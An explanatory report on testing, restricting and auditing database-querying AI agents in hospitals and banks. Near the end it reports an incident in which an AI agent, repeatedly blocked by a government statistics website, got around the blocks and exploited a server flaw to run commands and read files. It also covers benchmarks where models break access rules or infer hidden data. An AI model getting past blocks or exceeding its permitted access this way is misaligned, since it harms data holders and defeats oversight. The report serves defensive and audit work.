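An acceptance test is a fixed set of questions that the agent must answer well enough before anyone relies on it. The questions should come from the people who will use the agent. A hospital without an agent can collect the requests that doctors and managers sent to its analysts over the past six months. It should keep the original wording, because clarifying vague questions makes the test easier than real use. The liver-cancer questions came from people who already knew the dataset, and Far and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for newcomers.

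The hospital should then sort the questions by type, such as looking up one value, adding up figures from several tables or counting a group of patients. The test should include enough questions of each rare type to reveal the agent's weaknesses, but its average error rate will then differ from the one users experience. Suppose an agent is wrong on 1% of balance lookups and 20% of totals. If 90% of a bank's real questions are lookups and the rest are totals, users will get a wrong answer 2.9% of the time. A test with equal numbers of both would give an error rate of 10.5%. The bank should report the error rate for each type separately and weight any overall rate by the real proportions.

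The choice of test records matters as much as the choice of questions, because the faulty loan query described earlier went wrong only for some customers. A bank's test data should therefore include customers with no loans, customers with several loans, and customers with missing income records or closed accounts.

The test should include some questions that the database can't answer. Every question in Kensho's test had a reference query, so the test could not show whether a system would decline when it should. A hospital can use requests that its analysts had to turn down, and add plausible questions about data it doesn't hold. It should also include ambiguous questions and count a request for clarification as the right response.

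### Writing the reference answers

Two experts should independently write a reference answer to each question before seeing the agent's answer. At least one should know the schema well, and at least one should know the medicine or the lending rules. If their results differ, one of them has made a mistake or the question has more than one meaning.

Qiao and colleagues' quality check shows why one person is not enough to check questions for faults. Two annotators reviewed 500 difficult questions from EHR-Complex. One judged 25 faulty and the other 24, but they disagreed on 35, so they agreed on only seven faulty questions. After discussion, they settled on 25.

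The experts also need to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, including which columns are essential and how much rounding to allow. Far and colleagues accepted differences of up to 1% in figures such as averages. That tolerance is reasonable for a research summary, but a 1% error in a debt figure could move an applicant across a bank's limit.

A language model can help with marking, but its own errors limit what the test can show. Kensho used one for the roughly 40% of comparisons that simpler checks could not settle. People reviewed 50 of its verdicts and found two wrong answers marked as right. At that rate, the agent would get undeserved credit on about 1.6% of all questions, which exceeds the 1% error rate that a bank with a 99% accuracy threshold can accept. Two mistakes in 50 give only a rough estimate, but for such a bank a person should judge these comparisons.

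Sehanobish and colleagues spent about 30 minutes on a typical test question, including two or three rounds of review. At that pace, 300 questions would take 150 hours, and having a second expert write every answer would add to that.

### Keeping the test hidden

A model can do well on a public test because it has seen the answers. Memon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions from public datasets with the name of the database but no schema. Depending on the dataset, it reproduced between 48% and 92% of the reference queries word for word. Memorization may matter less when the model can explore the database. The accuracy of the researchers' Opus agent didn't fall when they renamed every table and column and reworded the questions. Still, a hospital can avoid this uncertainty by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

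The hospital's own staff can also spoil the test by rewriting the agent's instructions to fix the questions it failed. The next score will then no longer measure how well the agent handles new questions. Staff need a separate set of questions for development. Kensho kept its example queries apart from its test questions for this reason. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), which has AI agents build a text-to-SQL tool for a customer, warns them that "development results do not establish independent acceptance" on the customer's own questions. Once staff have used an acceptance question to improve the agent, they should move it to the development set and write a new one.

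### How many questions are enough

Suppose the agent answers *n* test questions without an error. Its true error rate *p* could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the questions are independent, the probability of no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability is 5%. Higher error rates would make a clean result even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

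*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Three hundred correct answers therefore support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If the agent makes some errors, the bank needs a larger test to support the same claim:

| Errors in the test | Questions needed to support a rate below 1% | Questions needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
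| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Opus 5.5 made six errors (2.6%) on Memon and colleagues' 227 questions. The upper bound on its error rate is about 5%, so the test could not have satisfied a bank that requires 99% accuracy.

The bank has to set the number of questions and the number of permitted errors before it starts. If it keeps adding questions until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer holds. It also has to count only the answers the agent delivers. If the agent answers 60% of the questions and declines the rest, the bank needs 500 questions to get 300 answers.

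Each class of question needs its own test, but some tests can be small. To show that it meets the hospital group's thresholds of 80% for patient counts, 90% for potassium levels and 99% for total debt, the agent would need about 15, 30 and 300 correct answers in a row, respectively. However, 15 questions are probably too few to cover the different ways managers ask for a count.

A short test that allows no errors will also reject many good agents. An agent that is wrong on 0.5% of questions has a 22% chance of answering 300 without an error. A test with 1,050 questions that allows five errors supports the same claim, and the same agent would have a 57% chance of passing it.

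The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people will ask and that one result doesn't predict another. Giancotti and colleagues ran the same 25 questions repeatedly and got 88% each time, which shows that the result was stable but doesn't make the sample any larger. With 22 of the 25 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 97%. Rewording questions has a similar limit. All of the roughly 52,000 tasks in EHR-Complex come from 796 query templates, and 50 versions of one template provide less information than 50 different templates would.

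Writing 3,000 separate questions would take about 1,500 hours at Kensho's pace. For a common request such as a customer's total debt, a bank's experts can save time by writing one careful reference query, running it for 3,000 randomly chosen customers and comparing the results with the agent's. This tests that request thoroughly, including on customers with unusual records, but doesn't show how well the agent handles other requests.

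### Asking the same question five times

An agent can answer a question correctly in the test and wrongly the next day, so a hospital has to measure consistency separately from average accuracy. Suppose an agent always answers 60% of questions correctly and answers the other 40% correctly half the time. Its average accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. If each question is run five times, the agent has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of answering a question in the second group correctly at least once, and a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of answering it correctly every time. Across both groups, it answers 99% of questions correctly at least once and 61% correctly every time.

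The last figure is all-*k* success, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all *k* runs (here, *k* = 5). This figure matters most to a hospital because a doctor normally asks once and cannot tell whether that run succeeded. The share of tasks with at least one success is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues measured all three in EHR-ChatQA, their test built around vague opening questions. It has 366 tasks in which a language model plays the user. In 286 of them the user gradually adds details, and in the other 80 the user changes course depending on what the agent finds. These are the results for three of the seven models, all from 2024 and 2025:

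| Model | Type of task | Average success | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Adding details | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adding details | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | Adding details | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% |
| o4-mini | Changing course | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Changing course | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | Changing course | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |

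On the first type of task, o4-mini's results are close to the invented example. The researchers set the agents to vary as little as possible, so they attribute the differences between runs to the simulated user's wording. In one case, an agent had already found the patients with diabetes, and it handled the follow-up "How many of those are over 65?" correctly. When the user instead wrote "And what about their age, specifically over 65?", the agent dropped the diabetes condition and searched all patients.

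Newer models are more consistent, at least on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy. They ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would succeed in repeated tries:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
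|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The results show that models with similar average accuracy can differ much more in consistency. Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the strictest measure. These figures don't predict how a database agent will perform, because the models had no tools and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

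They also show that repeating a question can fail to expose errors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on one try as on four, so when it failed a question, it usually failed every time. Detecting such errors requires a reference answer, since even five identical answers can all be wrong.

A hospital should therefore run each acceptance question several times, with some changes in wording, and count the question as failed if any run gives a wrong answer. This costs little compared with writing the questions. Opus 5.5 cost Memon and colleagues about 2 cents per BIRD question, so five runs of 300 questions would cost around $30 at that rate. The hospital should still use 300, not 1,500, as *n* in the formula, because the extra runs are not new questions.

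### Repeating the test after a change

A hospital or bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the documentation or the schema. FLINT's score on deals fell by 25 percentage points when its developers removed 18 example queries, although the model stayed the same. Cost-saving settings can affect results as much. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistent answers to mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

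The model can also change without the hospital choosing to change it. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A contract should require notice of such changes, and the hospital should record which model version answered during each test.

Reference answers go out of date as patients are admitted and loans are repaid. Testers can either use a fixed copy of the data or store the reference queries and rerun them for each test. After a schema change, experts have to check that those queries still mean the same thing.

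Each time a bank retests an agent on the same questions, it becomes more likely that some version will pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. If the bank tries 20 versions with that error rate and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one answers every question correctly is about 64%. The bank should use its development questions to choose a version, then test only that version on unused acceptance questions.

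## Restricting what the agent can read

An agent can pass its accuracy test and still reveal information to someone who has no right to it. A hospital or bank therefore has to limit which records the agent can open for each user. Language models don't reliably enforce such limits. When researchers gave GPT-5 a list of permitted columns with each question, it broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three benchmarks and in 17.8% on the hardest. The database should enforce the limits instead, and the agent should have no more access than the person it is working for.

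An organisation can connect an agent to its data in four main ways, listed here from narrowest to widest:

| Arrangement | Gain | Loss | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library of approved queries | Experts can check every query in advance | No answers to questions that nobody anticipated | The program that fills in and runs the queries |
| Prepared views | Free questions about a selected part of the data | Any detail the views leave out | The database |
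| Free queries under the user's own permissions | Any question about data the user may see | Answers may be incomplete without warning | The database, separately for each user |
| Free queries under a shared account | Quick setup | The database can't tell users apart | The program around the model, or only the model's instructions |

### A fixed library of approved queries

In the narrowest arrangement, the model doesn't write SQL. Experts write a small set of queries with blanks, and the model chooses one and supplies the missing values. A query for share prices might look like this:

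```sql
SELECT trading_day, closing_price
FROM prices
WHERE ticker = :ticker
ORDER BY trading_day DESC
LIMIT :days;
```

*FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about market prices and company accounts using a library of prewritten queries. If someone asks for NVIDIA's latest 10 closing prices, the model picks the matching query and supplies "NVDA" and 10. An ordinary program then checks those values and runs the query. The system completed every task in the paper's tests, while one that wrote its own SQL failed some, cost more and took longer. The tests favoured the library, because they used common requests of the kind its queries were written for.

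A library also suits the questions where errors would do the most harm. A bank that requires 99% accuracy for total debt could have an expert write and test the query for it once. The model could still choose the wrong query or supply the wrong value. In Kim and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models matched almost every company in the NASDAQ-100 index to its ticker symbol but made more mistakes on the larger S&P 500. In a hospital, a similar mistake could bring up the wrong patient, so it would be safer for the program to take the patient number from the record the doctor has open.

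An approved query can still expose records that the user shouldn't see. If the query has a blank for the patient number, it will return any patient's results, including those of the user's neighbour, unless the program or the database also checks whether the user may see them.

### Prepared views

A view is a stored query that users can read like a table. A bank could create one with one row per customer showing total debt and average monthly income, and let the agent read this view but not the tables behind it. The agent could then answer questions nobody had planned for, such as how many customers owe more than a year's income. It could not repeat the faulty join that doubled a customer's debt, because the view would already contain the correct totals. It also could not show a loan officer the customer's payments to a cancer clinic, because the view would not include individual payments.

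However, the loan officer could no longer ask which of the customer's loans is overdue unless someone added that information to the view. A mistake in the view would also affect everyone who uses it.

Views can also widen access by accident. In PostgreSQL, a view normally reads the underlying tables with its owner's permissions, which is how the agent can see a total without being able to read the loans. But if an administrator with access to every ward creates a view of patient records, a nurse allowed to use the view could see records from every ward. PostgreSQL can apply the user's permissions instead, but the administrator has to switch that setting on.

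### Free queries under the user's own permissions

Role-based access control gives each person the permissions of their job role, such as ward nurse or loan officer. Two other controls make those permissions more precise. Column masking hides or replaces the values in a column, and row-level security limits which rows of a table each user can see.

Suppose a nurse on ward 4 may see only the patients who are currently there. The hospital's table of stays contains three rows:

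| Patient | Ward | Discharged | Potassium | Insurance number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 4 | | 4.1 | 5501 |
| Brook | 4 | June 2 | 3.9 | 7304 |
| Costa | 7 | | 5.6 | 6127 |

The ward nurse role lets the nurse read this table but not the payroll. A mask replaces the insurance numbers with asterisks. In PostgreSQL, the row-level rule could look like this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_ward ON stays
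FOR SELECT TO ward_nurse
USING (discharged IS NULL
       AND ward = (SELECT ward FROM staff
                   WHERE login = current_user));
```

Once an administrator has switched on row-level security for the table, the database adds this condition to every query a ward nurse runs. It looks up the nurse's ward from the login name. If the agent connects under that login and asks for the whole table, the database returns one row:

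| Patient | Ward | Discharged | Potassium | Insurance number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 4 | | 4.1 | **** |

Costa's record stays hidden however the nurse phrases the question and whatever query the model writes.

The main drawback is that hidden rows can cause errors the user doesn't notice. If the nurse asks whether anyone in the hospital has a potassium level above 5.5, the query returns no rows, and the agent may answer that nobody does, even though Costa's level is 5.6. The agent should state the scope of its answer, for example "among patients now on ward 4". The hospital should also run its acceptance test under each role's permissions, since an agent that does well with an administrator's account may make this kind of error with a nurse's.

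The user's permissions can also be too broad for an agent. Hospitals often let doctors open any patient's record because they can't predict who will need urgent care. A doctor reads those records one at a time, but an agent with the same permissions could retrieve 10,000 in a minute. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule is one reason to limit how many patients' records the agent can retrieve per request. If the hospital has an emergency override that opens hidden records, only a person should be able to use it.

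### Free queries under a shared account

Many applications connect to their database through one account that serves all users. This is the easiest way to install an agent, because nobody has to link each user's login to the database. But the account needs access to everything any user might ask for.

In the ward example, the shared account would need permission to read the records of all wards. When the nurse on ward 4 asks for the list of patients, the agent can retrieve all three rows, including Costa's. The database doesn't apply the nurse's own restrictions because the agent is connected through the shared account. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad rights on behalf of someone who has fewer.

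The program around the model could add the ward condition to each query before running it, but it would have to do so correctly for every query the model might write, including nested ones. Alternatively, it could record the nurse's identity in a session setting at the start of each request, and the row-level rule could use that setting. But in PostgreSQL, anyone who can run arbitrary commands can change an ordinary session setting, so an agent could switch the session from ward 4 to ward 7 unless the program prevented it.

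A shared account is reasonable when all users have the same rights, as with published statistics. For patient records or credit files, a shared account would leave the hospital or bank relying on its own program to limit what each user can read, which the database can already do.

### Testing whether models follow access rules

The easiest way to restrict what a model reads through a shared account is to tell it who the user is and what that person may see. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tests how well this works. It starts with 3,160 questions about 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a newer benchmark whose tasks include changing data as well as reading it.

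A language model proposed job roles for each database and the columns each role could use. Software rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too permissive. Four people with database expertise then reviewed each set, and at least three had to approve it. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed on the first attempt, 16 passed after the model revised them, and the reviewers corrected the other nine. The researchers also added two or three roles per database with broad but incomplete access, chosen at random.

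Pairing each question with every role for its database produced 21,502 cases. A program then listed the tables, columns and operations in each reference query. It marked a request as allowed if the role had permission for all of them and as forbidden otherwise. Each response had one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Allowed | A permitted query with the right result |
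| Wrong | Allowed | A permitted query with the wrong result |
| Over-refusal | Allowed | A refusal |
| Proper refusal | Forbidden | A refusal |
| Violation correct | Forbidden, or allowed but answered with forbidden data | A query with the right result |
| Violation wrong | Forbidden, or allowed but answered with forbidden data | A query with the wrong result |

An ordinary benchmark would give full marks for "violation correct". The violation rate is the share of all cases with either of the last two outcomes:

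| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| *Share of requests that were forbidden* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

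Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model trained specifically to write SQL, hardly followed the rules at all, since a model that never refused would have a violation rate at least as high as the share of forbidden requests. If all of GPT-5's violations involved forbidden requests, it mishandled about 6% of those requests on Spider, 16% on BIRD and 23% on LiveSQLBench, which is higher than its violation rates across all requests. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

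However, many violations would not have exposed forbidden data. In an average run of BIRD's 1,534 questions, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations. In 69 of them, it tried to use a forbidden column, which the database could have blocked. In the other 126 or so, it used only permitted columns to answer a request it should have refused, and most of those answers were wrong. For example, a loan officer without access to income records might ask for a customer's income and instead receive the total paid into the customer's account. Database permissions would not block this query because it uses only permitted columns. A few of these answers may have been legitimate, since the benchmark doesn't account for whether another, permitted query could answer the question.

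### Why harder questions cause more violations

BIRD's annotators graded its questions by difficulty. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 11.2% on moderate ones and 13.3% on the hardest. Across all the models, the rate also rose with the number of joins in the reference query. Fei and Yang suggest that on harder tasks models focus more on writing a working query and less on the rules.

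A simpler reason is that harder questions need more columns, so a role is more likely to lack permission for one of them. The violation rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which never refused an allowed request, gives a rough idea of how many requests were forbidden at each difficulty level. On BIRD, it rose from 61% on simple questions to 81% on the hardest. By that estimate, GPT-5 mishandled about 16% of the forbidden requests at every level, so most of the increase in its violation rate on BIRD seems to come from having more requests to refuse.

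That is only part of the explanation. By the same rough calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash mishandled about 9% of the forbidden requests among Spider's easy questions and 34% among its hardest. A query that joins five tables also gives a model more chances to overlook a forbidden column. Hospital and bank databases tend to need such queries, so a low violation rate on simple tables is weak evidence of how an agent will behave there.

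### Why instructions can't replace database permissions

Developers often try to restrict what a model reads by describing only the permitted columns to it. Fei and Yang found that, on BIRD, this reduced the violation rate of DeepSeek's coding version from 50% to 40% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 13% to 27%. GPT-5-mini answered with unsuitable permitted columns about twice as often and also guessed the names of hidden columns. A model that doesn't know a column exists has less reason to refuse a question that requires it. A list of forbidden columns might help it refuse, although column names can themselves reveal something about the data.

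Further training on examples with roles cut Llama3-SQLCoder-8B's violation rate on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the model then refused allowed requests in 20% of all cases, up from none. On BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on, the share of allowed requests it answered correctly fell from 38% to 17%. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and harmed others.

An earlier benchmark, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a second model could check the first model's queries. It gave each Spider and BIRD database four roles, ranging from full access to access to a few non-sensitive tables. In one design, a single model decided whether to answer and wrote the query. In the other, one model wrote the query and another compared it with the user's permissions.

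The separate check usually worked better than doing everything in one step. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini refused 76% of forbidden requests in one step and 95% with the check, though about 23% of the requests it refused with the check should have been allowed. With worked examples added to the prompt, the version with the check refused only 62% of the forbidden requests. On Spider, a DeepSeek model refused slightly fewer forbidden requests with the check, 87% instead of 92%, but fewer of its refusals were mistaken.

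Klisura and colleagues were more positive about further training, finding that it gave a better balance between refusing and answering correctly. But all their systems became less reliable as the access rules grew longer and more complex, and a hospital's rules are likely to be both.

A check that catches 95% of forbidden requests still lets through 50 of every 1,000 such requests. Comparing the columns in a query with a list of permitted columns doesn't require a language model. Both research teams used ordinary programs to do this when they labelled their test cases, and databases do it whenever someone runs a query. A user can also persuade a model to ignore its instructions, which won't work on a database, and text stored in the records can mislead an agent.

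Telling the model what the user may see is still useful. If the database simply rejects a query, the user gets an error message and the agent may keep trying variations. A model that has been given the rules can explain the refusal or find a permitted way to answer. It is therefore worth measuring how well a model follows access rules, as long as the database enforces them.

### What permissions miss

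Database permissions control which values a query can use, but not what someone can work out from those values. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply the two to get the salary. Similarly, a hospital clerk who can see prescriptions but not diagnoses may be able to infer some diagnoses, because some drugs treat only one disease. An agent makes such inferences easier because it can combine several tables in seconds, and the user doesn't need to know where to look.

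Neither benchmark measures this kind of disclosure. A hospital can look for it by checking whether someone could reconstruct each hidden column from the other columns visible to the role. If so, the hospital has to hide some of those columns too or accept the risk. For instance, a clerk who orders drugs needs the prescription list but may not need the patients' names beside it.

Masked data can also leak through query filters. Microsoft's SQL Server masks values in a query's results but still filters on the real values. A user who can't see salaries can still search for people who earn between 49,999 and 50,001, and an agent that writes several queries per question could easily do the same.

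Totals can also identify people. Suppose a researcher is allowed to see counts of patients but not names, and asks how many women over 90 on ward 4 have hepatitis C. If the ward has only one woman over 90, the count reveals whether she has the disease.

Hospitals often withhold small counts for this reason, but a minimum count of 10, for example, doesn't fully solve the problem. The researcher could ask how many patients in the hospital have hepatitis C and get 12, then exclude women over 90 on ward 4 and get 11. Both counts are above the minimum, but if there is only one woman over 90 on that ward, the difference shows that she has the disease. An agent that runs many exploratory queries could run such a pair by accident. A prepared view with fixed groups, such as one count per disease for the whole hospital, prevents this comparison. Adding small random changes to the counts also helps,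 but makes every answer slightly wrong.

Permissions don't control where data go after the database returns them. If another company hosts the model, that company receives every row the agent passes to it. To limit this exposure, the hospital can have the database do the counting and replace names with codes before the data reach the model. It can also have the program show the result directly to the user, so that the model receives only the question and the schema.

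The drawback of the last option is that a model that can't see the results can't detect errors in them. In the earlier example, the agent would not see that its search for Lopressor had found nobody, so nothing would prompt it to try the generic name. The program could give the model only the number of rows a query returned, or whether a count was zero. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids the transfer, but limits the hospital to models it can host.

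The program must also keep users' sessions separate. If it saves a result that it retrieved for a doctor and reuses it to answer a nurse, the nurse sees data that the database would have withheld.

### Agents that the data holder did not deploy

Even if a hospital or agency restricts what its own agents can read, other organizations' agents may still reach its data. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The website repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public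 data from another Australian agency, and that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The agent did not need a password. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the website, that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics.

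In another case, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the June incidents involved four agencies.

The agent belonged to someone else, so Services Australia could not have prevented the breach by writing better instructions for it. A role for each user would not have helped either, because the agent entered through a flaw in the server and never logged in. The damage from such a breach depends on what the server can reach. A public website should therefore run on a separate system that holds only data meant for publication, and its account should not be able to open patient records. The server that runs a hospital's own agent should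 also have limited access. If it holds a password to the entire database, anyone who takes control of it can bypass the limits on individual users.

The data holder also can't rely on the agent's owner to warn it quickly. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff found it the next day.

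## Keeping a record that an auditor can follow

A hospital or bank needs an audit trail to show what an agent read and how it reached a figure, because permissions only limit what the agent can read. An audit trail is a protected record of who or what accessed the data, when, on whose behalf and by which query. The most valuable part is each query saved with its result, because an auditor can check both without trusting the agent. Ordinary database logs record too little, and no finished standard specifies what an agent's log should contain. There is also little evidence that logs prevent harm unless someone reads them and acts on what they find.

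### What the auditor has to find out

Suppose the loan applicant whose debt the agent doubled complains six months after the refusal. The bank's auditor needs to know:

- who asked about the customer, and on whose authority
- what the agent read
- which query produced the figure of 30,000
- what the loan officer saw on the screen
- what the officer decided.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add two requirements. The auditor must be able to check the agent's actions against the organisation's rules, and must have grounds to trust that nobody has altered the record. They show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if officers may look up only people who have applied for a loan, an auditor can't tell from a log without application numbers whether the officers followed the rule.

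### Why ordinary database logs fall short

A database can log the text of each query, the account that ran it and the time. It doesn't normally keep the rows returned, and it can't log the user's question or the agent's written answer because it never receives them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose log records that it called a database, but not the query or the data that came back, so an auditor can't use the log to reconstruct what happened.

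When an agent uses a shared account, the logs don't show which person was behind each query. Running the agent under the user's own login identifies the person, but the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log. If 4,000 patient records were opened under a nurse's login, investigators couldn't tell from the logs whether the nurse or a faulty agent had opened them.

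The log has to name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens (digital passes) that identify both. The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice in *Back to the Future*, and says shared credentials cause particular trouble with financial transactions and health data. A hospital whose database can't read such tokens could give each nurse a second login that only the agent uses. The row-level rules would then have to recognise both logins.

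Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every system in such a chain trace authority back to a person. A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by letting only one agent query the database.

One question can also trigger many queries. The agent that looked for Lopressor, for example, had to count twice. In a busy database log, its queries are mixed with other users'. Unless the agent's queries share a request number, an auditor can't tell which count reached the doctor.

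The log should also record failed attempts. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contained only the final email, this would look like an ordinary success. Similarly, a database agent might be refused access to a salary column and then work out the salaries from other columns.

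Hospital record systems keep detailed access logs, but these were designed for human users. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some log rows from an Epic system. Each row gives a worker, a patient, a time and an action such as selecting the medications tab, but no reason for the access. An agent that writes SQL doesn't select tabs, and if it queries a separate copy of the data, its queries may not appear in the record system's log.

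Finally, the data, the model or its instructions may have changed since the request. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use that day, and who approved them. Organisations often have this information scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

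### A complete entry for one request

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the purpose of each action, the authority for it, its inputs and outputs, any delegation, the outcome of permission checks and the links between steps. For the loan example, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and step | Request 20881, query 2 of 2 |
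| Time | May 12, 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User | M. Ortiz, loan officer |
| Agent | credit-agent-3, acting for M. Ortiz |
| Authority | Loan application 8841, from customer 417 |
| Question | "What does customer 417 owe, and what do they earn a month?" |
| Versions | Model, instructions, schema description and settings, each with its version number |
| Permission check | Both tables allowed for loan officers |
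| Query | Full SQL text, including the join of loans and income records |
| Data | Both tables as they stood at 10:42:07 |
| Result | One row: 30,000 and 3,200 |
| Shown to the user | "Total debt 30,000, average monthly income 3,200" |
| Decision | Refused on May 13 by M. Ortiz: excessive obligations in relation to income |

An auditor who knows SQL could spot the faulty join in this entry. To prove that the customer owed 15,000, the auditor also needs the loan balances as of May 12. The saved result contains only the doubled total, and the customer may have made repayments since. The bank therefore has to keep dated copies of the tables or a history of changes to each row.

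The record needs separate fields for the result and the text shown to the user, because the agent can read a correct result and then misdescribe it. For example, gpt-oss-20B presented event numbers as invoice numbers, an error that an auditor could not have found from a log of only queries and results.

The decision is usually stored in a separate system from the agent's log, and the simplest way to connect the two is to save the request number in the loan file. If an answer contains several figures, each also needs a link to its own query. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that makes such links, because even with a detailed log, reviewers must still work out which of an agent's many steps support a given conclusion.

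Buyers can't yet ask for a product that meets a recognised standard. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, writes that the Model Context Protocol, the most common way to connect agents to data sources, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission, linked by a common identifier. Their September draft has no official standing. It is a proposal to the IETF, which develops internet standards. The history of a first request for a session on the subject in July shows that the IETF declined it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a session took place at the IETF's later San Francisco meeting.

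NIST is also at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but NIST's demonstration project was still only planned in November. For now, a hospital or bank should write the log fields it needs into its contract with the supplier.

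### Recording, repeating and explaining

Recording an agent's work, repeating it and explaining it are different things, and a bank can do one without the others. People often assume that a good log also makes the work repeatable and explains it.

A recording shows what happened on May 12. It doesn't require anyone to run the agent again.

Repeating can mean running either the saved query or the whole agent. If the data are the same, the saved query should return 30,000 again unless, for example, it uses today's date or takes the first ten rows without fully specifying their order. Running the whole agent again is much less reliable. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe language models as non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. The supplier may also have retired the model since. If the agent returns 15,000 in November, that doesn't show what Ortiz saw in May.

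The query text shows why the figure is 30,000, which is enough to correct the applicant's file, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that join. The bank can look for the cause by testing similar questions, though it may not find one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of the logs. A single agent that runs two queries should be easier to diagnose.

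### What the model's own account is worth

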